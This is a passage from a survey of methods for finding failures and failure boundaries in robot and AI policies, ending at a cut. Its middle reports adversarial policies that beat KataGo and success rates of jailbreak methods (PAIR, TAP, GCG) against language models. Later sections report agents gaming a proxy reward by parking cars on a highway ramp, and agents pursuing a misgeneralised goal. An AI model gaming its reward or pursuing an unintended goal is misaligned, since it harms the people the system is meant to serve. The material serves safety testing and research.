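The factor 1.96 is a convention. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces it with the square root of a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The new factor averages about 1.25 and exceeds 1.96 in about 15% of rounds, so the search mostly refines the boundary but sometimes explores more widely. In *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020), a robot uses the straddle rule to choose practice trials that show where a skill starts to work.

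### Smooth models and real cliffs

A Gaussian process with a smooth correlation function fits a true jump poorly. Suppose the robot walks 20 metres whenever friction is above 0.30 and 1 metre whenever it is below, and the engineers have tested only 0.25 and 0.35. A smooth model interpolates a slope between the two results. If the slope is roughly straight, the estimated boundary is at a friction of about 0.32 for a requirement of 15 metres and about 0.27 for a requirement of 5 metres, although the true boundary is 0.30 for both.

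More tests in the gap reduce this error, but with several parameters the search has to close the gap along the whole boundary. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes a more basic difficulty. If the score jumps from 1 to 20 metres, no condition scores 15, so the level set at 15 metres is empty even though the boundary exists.

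Their remedy is to ignore the height of the jump. They label each test as a pass or a fail and train a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary where it leaves the widest margin between the two groups. An older remedy, the treed Gaussian process, splits the space into pieces and fits a separate model to each, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many jumps or their shapes are complicated.

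A classifier still needs well-placed tests. Testing the points closest to the estimated boundary tends to put many tests on the same stretch. Betti and colleagues instead simulate particles that slide along the boundary, then test a widely spaced selection of the places they reach.

The comparison used 200 different starting samples. On a winding boundary in two dimensions, testing the closest points missed whole sections, so the largest gap between the true and estimated boundaries was bigger than with random sampling. On an even more winding boundary, random sampling was the best method early on. The sliding method did best overall, and its advantage grew with the number of parameters. In simulations whose outputs jump, such as a disc rolling over terrain with two dips, classifiers also generally located the boundary better than Gaussian processes with the straddle rule.

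These simulators always gave the same result for the same input, and Betti and colleagues leave noisy simulators for future work. Most robot policies would need repeated trials or a model that accounts for randomness. A pass-or-fail boundary also cannot distinguish a cliff from a gradual decline. To measure how quickly success falls, engineers still need a short sweep across the boundary, with many episodes per point.

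### Bayesian Safety Validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) maps failures to estimate how often a system would fail in use. The method needs the system and an operational model p(x), which gives the likelihood of each condition in service. It fits a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results and converts the output into a failure probability f(x) with a logistic function. It also uses a rougher correlation function than usual, which lets the Gaussian process change more between nearby points.

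In each round t, the method picks three points:

1. **Exploration:** the point with the largest σ(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), where α is a constant.
2. **Boundary refinement:** the point with the largest [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt).
3. **Failure sampling:** a random point from the predicted failure region, with likelier conditions chosen more often.

f(1 − f) is largest when the failure probability f is 50%, so the second rule gives more weight to conditions near the predicted boundary. The exponent makes the search start with likely conditions and later spread to less likely ones. With α = 1, a condition 100 times less likely than another gets 1% of the other's weight in the first round, 10% in the second and 63% in the tenth.

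Moss and colleagues first tested their method on three artificial problems with two parameters and known failure regions. For comparison, they ran ordinary random sampling and an adaptive version of it, population Monte Carlo, with up to 252,500 samples per run. The new method reached a smaller error in every case, and its estimate settled within 1,000 samples, or close to 100 in two of the problems.

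To compare how well the methods mapped the boundary, Moss and colleagues also fitted the same model to 999 points chosen either by their adaptive rules or by one of four non-adaptive methods, such as a grid. On the first problem, the model misclassified 0.02% of the space with adaptive points and 0.7% to 0.9% with the others. On the third, it misclassified 0.16% with adaptive points and 1.0% to 1.4% with the others.

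Boundary refinement did badly without exploration. On a problem with two separate square failure regions, Moss and colleagues gave each combination of rules 90 samples:

| Rules used | Error in failure probability | Space classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement only | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling only | 21.7% | 96.0% |
| All three | 3.6% | 97.8% |

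A search that only refines the boundary it has already found can miss the other region completely. At this small budget, exploration alone mapped the space about as well as all three rules together.

The method also worked on a system with random outcomes, in which an agent must estimate its position from noisy readings before stopping at a target. About 9% of the method's tests produced one rare type of failure, compared with 0.041% of tests drawn from normal conditions.

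The most realistic test used a neural network that finds runways in camera images during landing. Moss and colleagues varied the glide slope and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 images. Its estimated failure probability in service was 0.58%, so sampling the same number of images from normal conditions would have produced about 6 failures. The detector's true failure boundary is unknown, so the accuracy of the map is uncertain. The network is also not a policy, since it reads images but doesn't control the aircraft.

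A steep fitted surface is also poor evidence of a cliff. Moss and colleagues set in advance the steepness of the logistic function and the distance over which results are correlated, so the steepness of the surface depends partly on those choices.

### ROBOGATE and the meaning of its risk score

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) applied a simpler two-stage search to a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. Kim works for AgentAI, the company that makes the software. The search mapped the failure boundary of a hand-written controller, not a learned policy. Kim also tested seven learned models on a separate set of 68 scenarios, but all seven failed every scenario, so there was no boundary to map.

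The first stage ran 10,000 episodes that varied eight parameters, including friction, object mass and errors in the arm's joint positions. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept the part where average success was between 30% and 70%. The second stage ran another 10,000 episodes with each continuous parameter limited to the part Kim had kept.

This targeting did not work well. Only 31.1% of the second-stage episodes fell in the 30% to 70% zone, although Kim expected about 40% from uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges. One likely reason is that each bin averages over all the other parameters. A friction bin with 50% success may contain light objects that the arm nearly always lifts and heavy ones that it nearly always drops, with few conditions near the boundary.

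Kim then fitted a logistic model of failure risk. Its AUC (area under the curve) rose from 0.754 with the first stage to 0.780 with both. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5. With both stages, the model still ranks 22% of such pairs wrongly, which makes it a weak basis for approving individual conditions.

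The improvement is not good evidence for the two-stage search either. Kim presents a comparison of strategies with 20,000 episodes each, but uniform sampling has the same figure, 0.754, as the first stage alone, and the figure for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate.

An AUC is also a poor measure of sharpness, because it depends on the range tested. If engineers tested policy A at frictions spread evenly from 0 to 0.60 and ranked the risks by friction, the AUC would be 0.998. Testing only from 0.28 to 0.32 would give the same policy an AUC of 0.78. A low AUC can also come from a gradual decline, or from a model that leaves out something important.

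The coefficients of Kim's simpler model of friction μ and mass m, in kilograms, are more informative:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

In the fitted model, success for an object of mass m kilograms falls from 90% to 10% over a friction change of 4.39/(3.691 − 1.400m). This change is 1.24 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 1.92 for a 1-kilogram object. Both are wider than the entire range tested, from 0.05 to 1.2, so the fitted curve is gradual. But the curve averages over the other six parameters, so it could hide steep drops that occur at different frictions under different conditions. Kim mentions a drop from 60% to 10% "within a narrow friction range at moderate mass". For a 0.5-kilogram object, the fitted model would spread that drop over a friction change of 0.87.

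The published boundary also contains an error. The formula gives a critical friction of 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object, but the text has 0.62. Anyone who relied on 0.62 would approve conditions in which the model predicts that the arm fails more often than it succeeds.

### Learned simulators near the boundary

Even an adaptive search needs many episodes, and robot time is expensive. A world model could make these episodes cheaper. This neural network predicts what a robot's camera will show after each action, so a policy can act inside the generated video without a physical robot or a hand-built simulator.

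Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether seven world models reproduce the failure boundaries of robot policies. Their main reference was RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. They moved, rotated or resized one object in steps, ran the policy ten times at each setting, and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

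Choosing pairs for their large observed differences tends to exaggerate them, so Zhang and colleagues finalized the list of pairs and then measured success again with ten new runs at each setting. They then ran the same policies ten times at each setting in every world model.

In the conventional simulator, moving a cup from 20 to 24 centimetres from its original position reduced success from 100% to 0%, as did turning a tray a further 20 degrees. With ten runs at each setting, both drops pass the first section's test. The 4-centimetre step is 5% of the 80 centimetres searched, so the cup result is a clear cliff on that scale. Because Zhang and colleagues looked for large drops, these cases do not show how common cliffs are.

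The next table compares the best world model for each kind of change with a second set of runs in the conventional simulator. The direction score is the share of pairs for which the model correctly predicted which setting was worse, with ties counted as wrong. The size error is the average error in the predicted change in success.

| Change | Direction correct, best model | Direction correct, simulator rerun | Size error, best model | Size error, simulator rerun |
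|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% | 45.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 95.0% | 49.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% | 50.0 points | 2.0 points |

A world model can understate a performance cliff or miss it entirely. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model predicted a smaller change than occurred in the simulator. When a bottle's rotation went from −60 to −80 degrees, a policy's success fell from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

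Results were even worse on LIBERO, the set of single-arm tasks described earlier. No model got the direction right in more than 17.5% of cases for any kind of change. Some models failed by underestimating success. When a book's rotation increased from 40 to 50 degrees, success in the conventional simulator fell from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% at both angles.

Because of these errors, bisection inside a world model could discard the half of the range that contains the real boundary, and the straddle rule would concentrate its tests in the wrong place. World models currently cannot replace reference tests near a boundary, though they may help suggest conditions to test.

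The boundary comparisons did not include a physical robot, so even a world model that matched the reference perfectly would only have reproduced another simulator's boundary. Such simulators can have faults, like the suspect suspension in the stunt-driving tests. Engineers can use a conventional simulator to narrow the search, but they need repeated trials on the real robot, on both sides of the predicted boundary, to confirm where it lies.

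## Adversarial search for failures

The adaptive methods above concentrate tests where the outcome is uncertain, to map the whole boundary. An adversarial search looks for a single condition, disturbance or opponent that makes the policy fail, and can stop as soon as it finds one. This makes it practical when failures are very rare, or when the input being varied is a long sequence, such as the gusts during a flight or an opponent's moves in a game. However, one failing case gives little information about the region around it.

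### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a learning agent chooses disturbances in a simulator and earns a reward for making the system under test fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed the reward to find the most likely path to a failure, since almost any system fails if the disturbances are violent enough. The tester supplies a model p(x | s), the probability density of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. The reward has three terms:

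- At every step before the end, the agent receives log p(x | s), which is higher for more ordinary disturbances.
- If the episode ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the episode ends without a failure, it loses d, the miss distance, which measures how close the system came to failing.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so among paths that fail, the most likely one scores highest. Until the search finds a failure, the miss distance guides it by giving higher scores to paths that come closer to failing.

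Suppose the four-legged robot receives four sideways shoves, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and falls if they add up to 4 or more. The log density of a shove of size z is −z²/2 plus a constant. One shove of 4 and three of zero reduce the total log density by 8 from its maximum, while four shoves of 1 reduce it by only 2. The second sequence is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the search should settle on four ordinary shoves in the same direction.

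The disturbances along this path are just large enough to make the robot fall. In general, when smaller disturbances are more likely, the most likely failure lies on the failure boundary, because any failure beyond it would still occur with slightly smaller, more likely disturbances. Adaptive stress testing therefore finds only one point on the boundary.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers computed its rules by numerical optimisation instead of training a neural network, but the search treats the system as a black box, so it would work the same way on a learned policy. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres.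 Simulated pilots always obeyed the system's instructions, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones.

The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling given the same computing time found no near-collisions.

These percentages don't measure the risk of collision, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and then searched each one with 1,000 or 2,000 simulations. When other researchers ran a later prototype on two large sets of random encounters, near-collisions occurred in about 2 to 4 of every 10,000.

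In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. In others, a pilot flew hard against an instruction before obeying it. The most useful discovery was that, in the three-aircraft tests, all three aircraft could receive conflicting messages and end up following the same climb rate, which kept them at similar heights. The development team already knew of this rare fault and was working on it.

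Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed to prevent a near-collision but its predecessor, TCAS, succeeded. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 such paths, which came from 10 of the positions. The reverse search, for encounters in which only TCAS failed, found 39 paths from 22 positions. This is consistent with the random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. But the number of failures a search finds depends on where it starts and how long it runs, so it doesn't measure how likely failure is.

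The density of a failing path is no substitute for the probability of failure either. Any long enough sequence of continuous disturbances has a tiny density, so the density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one two-aircraft failure doesn't show that such failures are rare. In the example with the shoves, the most likely failing path has a density of about 0.003, yet the robot falls in 2.3% of episodes, because the shoves in many other paths also add up to 4 or more.

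### Learning from a policy's earlier failures

The miss distance is not always available, and without it, pass/fail results can't guide the search until it finds a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) guided the search with failures from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker and failed more often.

Researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions. To find a failure of the final policy, they drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions at random from the task's usual range, ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. A prediction takes far less time than an episode, so they could screen thousands of conditions quickly.

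The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the first, a policy drove a car around tracks of varying shape, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the second, a humanoid robot had to stay standing from varying initial poses. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure, taking the median over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Median speed-up |
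|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once. A tester who ran fewer episodes would probably conclude that the policy never falls. The savings in time were smaller because the predictor had to be trained. Including that training, the guided search was 27 times faster on the driving task and 61 times faster on the humanoid.

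The method depends on the final policy failing in ways related to its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which shows how this can go wrong. They reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, most recent first. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none in one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed on others.

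The predictor can generalise from old failures to similar new conditions, but nothing in its training data would lead it to flag a kind of failure that the weaker policies never showed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient in that case. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that assigns a higher risk to conditions unlike any in its data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

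### Turning failures back into a probability

A search deliberately overrepresents dangerous conditions, so its raw failure rate is far too high. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight, equal to the probability of its condition in normal use divided by its probability in the test. If w is the weight and c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure probability over n tests is

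P̂ = (1/n) Σ w·c

Suppose 1% of the floors the robot encounters are wet, and it falls on 10% of wet floors and 0.01% of dry ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%. A test of 1,000 ordinary episodes has a one-in-three chance of showing no falls.

Now suppose engineers run 500 episodes on wet floors and 500 on dry ones. They should see about 50 falls on the wet floors and probably none on the dry ones. Each wet episode has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, close to the true rate.

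Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when the tester samples each condition in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of its failure probability. For this robot, that means testing on wet floors only 24% of the time. This gives the same precision as ordinary sampling with less than a sixth as many episodes.

A search that concentrates on the wrong conditions can underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the robot has an unknown weakness that makes it fall on 0.2% of dry floors, which raises its true failure rate to about 0.3%. If engineers expect trouble only on wet floors and run 990 of their 1,000 tests there, there is a 98% chance that the robot won't fall in any of the 10 dry tests. The estimate will then be about 0.1%, a third of the true rate. In the remaining 2% of cases, a single dry fall has a weight of 99 and raises the estimate by almost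 10 percentage points. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, even though nearly every individual estimate is too low.

Estimating the probability of failure is harder than finding a single failure, because the tests must cover every important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate this probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time. On the driving task, the guided method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. On the humanoid task, the guided method needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. These reductions, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than the speed-ups for finding one failure.

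### Finding several kinds of failure

A search that rewards the most likely failure tends to return the same kind again and again. A drone that can drift off its landing pad to the left or the right may drift left in every failure found. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead tried to generate the full variety of failures in their natural proportions. They used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new samples resembling its training data. (Many image generators work this way.) Their procedure is:

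1. Simulate 10,000 disturbance sequences from the normal model, and record how far each run stayed from failure.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce a disturbance sequence for any requested distance from failure.
3. Request sequences closer to failure than most of those so far, and simulate them.
4. Retrain the model on the runs that came closest to failing, and repeat until enough of the new runs fail.

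The last two steps lead the model towards failures gradually, even if none of the original 10,000 runs failed.

Delecki and colleagues compared this with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves, to the worst runs. They first collected 1,000 failures by ordinary random sampling to learn the true range. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion simulations and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The table gives results for the lander and for an F-16 fighter's automatic system for avoiding the ground. Coverage is the share of known failures with at least one generated failure nearby.

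| System | Method | Generated runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | None |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

Adaptive stress testing was good at making the lander fail but poor at finding the different ways it could fail, as expected from its reward. The F-16 tests perturbed 1,200 sensor readings per run, so high coverage there is a strong result.

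However, all the controllers were hand-written, and an engineer testing a new system would have no set of known failures to check coverage against. The generated failures also show only how common each kind is relative to the others, so the engineer would still need a weighted estimate like the one above to get an overall failure probability.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In a game, the disturbance can be an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Researchers had already trained opponents that beat simulated robots of below-human skill, but they had not shown whether far stronger policies would be harder to exploit.

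KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search, measured in visits per move, then examines possible continuations. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using the copy's network to predict its replies. The adversary began with random weights and played weak versions of KataGo before strong ones.

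The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and trained another adversary.

The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% when the program used 4,096 visits, enough to play well above human level. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched program at 10 million visits. Yet amateurs beat the adversary because it otherwise plays badly. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

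### Attempts to defend against the attack

KataGo's developer responded by adding hand-built ring positions to its training. The new networks played well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against these networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

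| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
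| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exposed a new kind of failure, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and a rule against repeating a board position then stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks were all variations on the ring. Human players find these variations only subtly different and no harder to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

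The defences increased the computation needed for an attack. The newly trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round defender, but it hardly ever won once the defender searched deeply. Defending against any fixed attack also took fairly little computation, but a new attack usually took less than the defence it defeated.

In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator said the program now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, thanks to more hand-built examples. He considers the underlying problem unsolved because the size of the ring, the groups inside it and the race to capture them can combine in too many ways to cover with examples.

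Newer network designs may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing transformer and convolutional blocks resisted the ring adversary better than a purely convolutional one. KataGo has also released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* credits them with stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But KataGo was already strong in ordinary positions, and a network's resistance to an existing adversary has been a poor predictor of its resistance to a new one trained against it.

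### Attacks on language models

Researchers run similar contests between language models, with one model writing prompts meant to draw harmful answers from another. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, then tested the defender with established attack methods that adapt their prompts to the target. Compared with the original model, the success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for PAIR and from 48.8% to 10.0% for TAP, two similar methods that write readable prompts. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build prompts that are often unreadable, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%.

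The defence worked best against readable prompts, the type it mainly targeted. The tests measured harmful answers to prompts, so they don't show how easily an opponent could make an agent fail partway through a long task that uses tools.

### What a search can and cannot establish

A tester can prove that a failure occurs in a simulator by replaying the disturbances that caused it. With importance sampling, the tester can also estimate how often such failures would occur, if the model of normal conditions is right. The aircraft simulator, for example, overstated the likelihood of some near-collisions because it left out the early warnings that make real pilots less likely to swerve suddenly.

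An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. When adaptive stress testing found no near-collision from 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starting positions, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. In the Go experiments, after three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did relatively poorly against the latest defender, which seemed to have become robust. But the final adversary beat all of the defenders, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

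Random testing is better than adversarial search for bounding a policy's failure rate. If a policy never fails in 300,000 random episodes, its failure rate in those conditions is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. An adversarial search of the same length that finds no failures gives no such bound, because nobody knows what share of the dangerous conditions it would have found. Neither result shows how far the safe region extends in any direction.

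### Does one failure make a cliff?

An adversarial failure can be called a cliff because performance can drop from nearly perfect to hopeless with no visible warning. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays far better than the best humans, yet it loses about 96% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. A small change to a ring of stones can turn a position KataGo handles well into one it loses. An operator who had tested only ordinary play would not expect these losses.

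One argument against treating a single adversarial failure as a cliff is that a cliff needs a measured width, and a single failure has none. Opponents' strategies don't lie on a numerical scale, so there may be no way to measure how close the one that causes the failure is to normal play. Even when the disturbances are numbers, many small ones can add up to a large change. Suppose an attacker shifts each of 1,200 independent sensor readings by 0.2 standard deviations. No single reading would look unusual, but random noise would push the readings as a whole that far in the attacker's chosen direction only about twice in a trillion runs.

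A failure found by adversarial search may not recur reliably. Uesato and colleagues' predictor selected conditions for the humanoid that were thousands of times more dangerous than average, but the robot fell in only about one episode in 33. It could always fall from a few of the selected poses, which would be evidence for a cliff, but only repeated runs from the same pose would show that.

A failure found by adversarial search probably shouldn't count as a cliff by itself, because "cliff" describes how performance changes between conditions. But engineers can use the failure to look for one. They can scale the disturbance from zero up to the size that caused the failure, run many episodes at each size, and measure the transition width, which is the range of sizes over which performance drops. If the robot falls after four shoves of size 1, they would test four shoves at smaller sizes, such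 as 0.5 and 0.6. The measured width applies only to that pattern of shoves, and performance could drop much more gradually with another pattern.

The Go experiments are a rough version of this test, in which the amount of search the defender does is varied. Against the nine-round defender, the newly trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% as the search grew eightfold, from 512 to 4,096 visits. The retrained ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell much more slowly. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, 16 times as many visits.

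## Phase-transition analyses of trained agents

Some researchers describe sudden changes in trained agents as phase transitions, the physics term for changes such as water freezing. Song and Cai used the term for steep drops in success as puzzles grew, but most of the work below concerns changes during training or between policies trained at different settings.

To analyze a phase transition, an experimenter varies a control parameter and measures an order parameter to tell which regime the system is in. For the delivery robot in the theory section, the control parameter is the energy penalty, and the order parameter could be the share of episodes in which the robot runs.

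### What separates a transition from a steep curve

A real phase transition gets sharper as the system grows. Suppose n people vote independently, each choosing "yes" with probability p. With 100 voters, the chance that "yes" wins rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from about 0.44 to 0.56. With 10,000 voters, the same rise happens between 0.494 and 0.506. The width of this range is about 1.28/√n, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. An ordinary steep curve keeps the same width at any system size.

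The curves for different sizes should also coincide after rescaling. For example, if we plot the chance of a "yes" against (p − 0.5)√n, large votes of every size fall on the same curve. A match like this is strong evidence for a theory, because the formula then gives the threshold for untested systems.

Some transitions produce two clusters of outcomes near the threshold, just as water at 0°C can be liquid or solid but not something in between. An average across runs can hide this split, so researchers have to look at individual runs.

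Transitions of this kind often show hysteresis, meaning the outcome depends on where the system started. For example, very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C, but ice melts once it warms past 0°C. One way to test for hysteresis is to slowly raise the delivery robot's energy penalty and then lower it again, as suggested in the theory section.

A real phase transition doesn't have to pass all four tests. For example, iron loses its magnetism smoothly as it heats up to a critical temperature, with no jump and no hysteresis in temperature, although the change is sharper in larger samples. The voters pass the sharpening test even though they don't influence each other. Only an infinitely large system has a true discontinuity, so describing a change in a neural network as a phase transition is always an analogy, which may hold more or less well.

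### Proxy rewards and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards and measured how the true reward changed with network size. The tasks were driving in simulated traffic, setting distancing rules in an epidemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a simulated patient.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Called a phase transition |
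|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
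| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The best-known case is a highway with a ramp:

1. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars. The policy controls the rest and sets their acceleration, based on the positions and speeds of the cars nearby.
2. The designers want short commutes but reward the policy for a high average speed.
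3. Small networks learn to merge from the ramp, which slows the highway traffic slightly.
4. Larger networks learn to stop their cars on the ramp. The highway cars no longer have to make room, so the average speed rises.
5. The people in the stopped cars never get anywhere, so the average commute gets much longer.

Suppose there are 20 highway cars and one car on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the car merges, all 21 drive at 22 metres per second and take 45 seconds. If it stops for ten minutes, the others drive at 25 metres per second. The average speed rises to 23.8 metres per second, but the average commute rises to 69 seconds, because the stopped car takes 640 seconds in all.

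For the delivery robot, changing the penalty changed which strategy earned more. Here the reward is the same at every network size, so the size must affect which strategy training finds. It isn't obvious why, since stopping a car seems to need very little computation. The policy that Pan and colleagues used as the trustworthy reference for this task had a single hidden layer of four units. They treat network size as a stand-in for how many policies training can search, but acknowledge that larger networks are not always more capable.

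The evidence for a change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for a sharp threshold. Pan and colleagues varied the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but they do not say how many seeds they trained at each size. Their follow-up test of methods for detecting bad policies used 10 to 23 policies per task. If each policy had its own size and the sizes were evenly spaced on a log scale, neighbouring networks would differ in size by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. There would then be only one run at each size, whereas the test in the first section needs at least six runs on each side, even when the switch is complete.

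The detection test can't fill this gap, because one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic and they left out the ambiguous ones. Leaving those out would make even a gradual decline look like a jump.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if the right and wrong goals rarely conflict in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training levels the cheese was in the top-left corner, so going to the corner worked as well as going to the cheese. The control parameter, α, was the share of training levels with the cheese placed at random. The order parameter was the mouse's return on such levels.

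They proved that when α is small, training could produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal, but not that it will. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most α on average compared with a perfect one. So if α is at most ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible average return could produce this mouse. With α at 1%, its average return is at most 0.01 below the maximum.

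Under standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, the mouse needed an α of about 10% to learn the right goal, as did the agent in a game with keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. Below these values, the policies still did well on the ordinary levels but competently pursued the wrong goal on the others.

The threshold also depends on the training method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour levels with high regret, where the policy's return falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods repeat the rare levels more often. In the corner game, all of them worked at an α of 1%. The most advanced method worked in all three games down to an α of 0.001%, the smallest positive value tested, when it had the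 exact best return for each level. When it had to estimate the best return, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys.

It is less clear that the mouse switches abruptly from one goal to the other. The published curves are averages over seeds (eight in the corner game), so they could hide two clusters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested one trained policy per setting with the cheese at 122 different positions in the same maze. As α rose, the policy reached the cheese at a growing share of these positions, though it still missed some. This looks more like a goal spreading gradually across the maze than an abrupt switch.

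### Stages within a single training run

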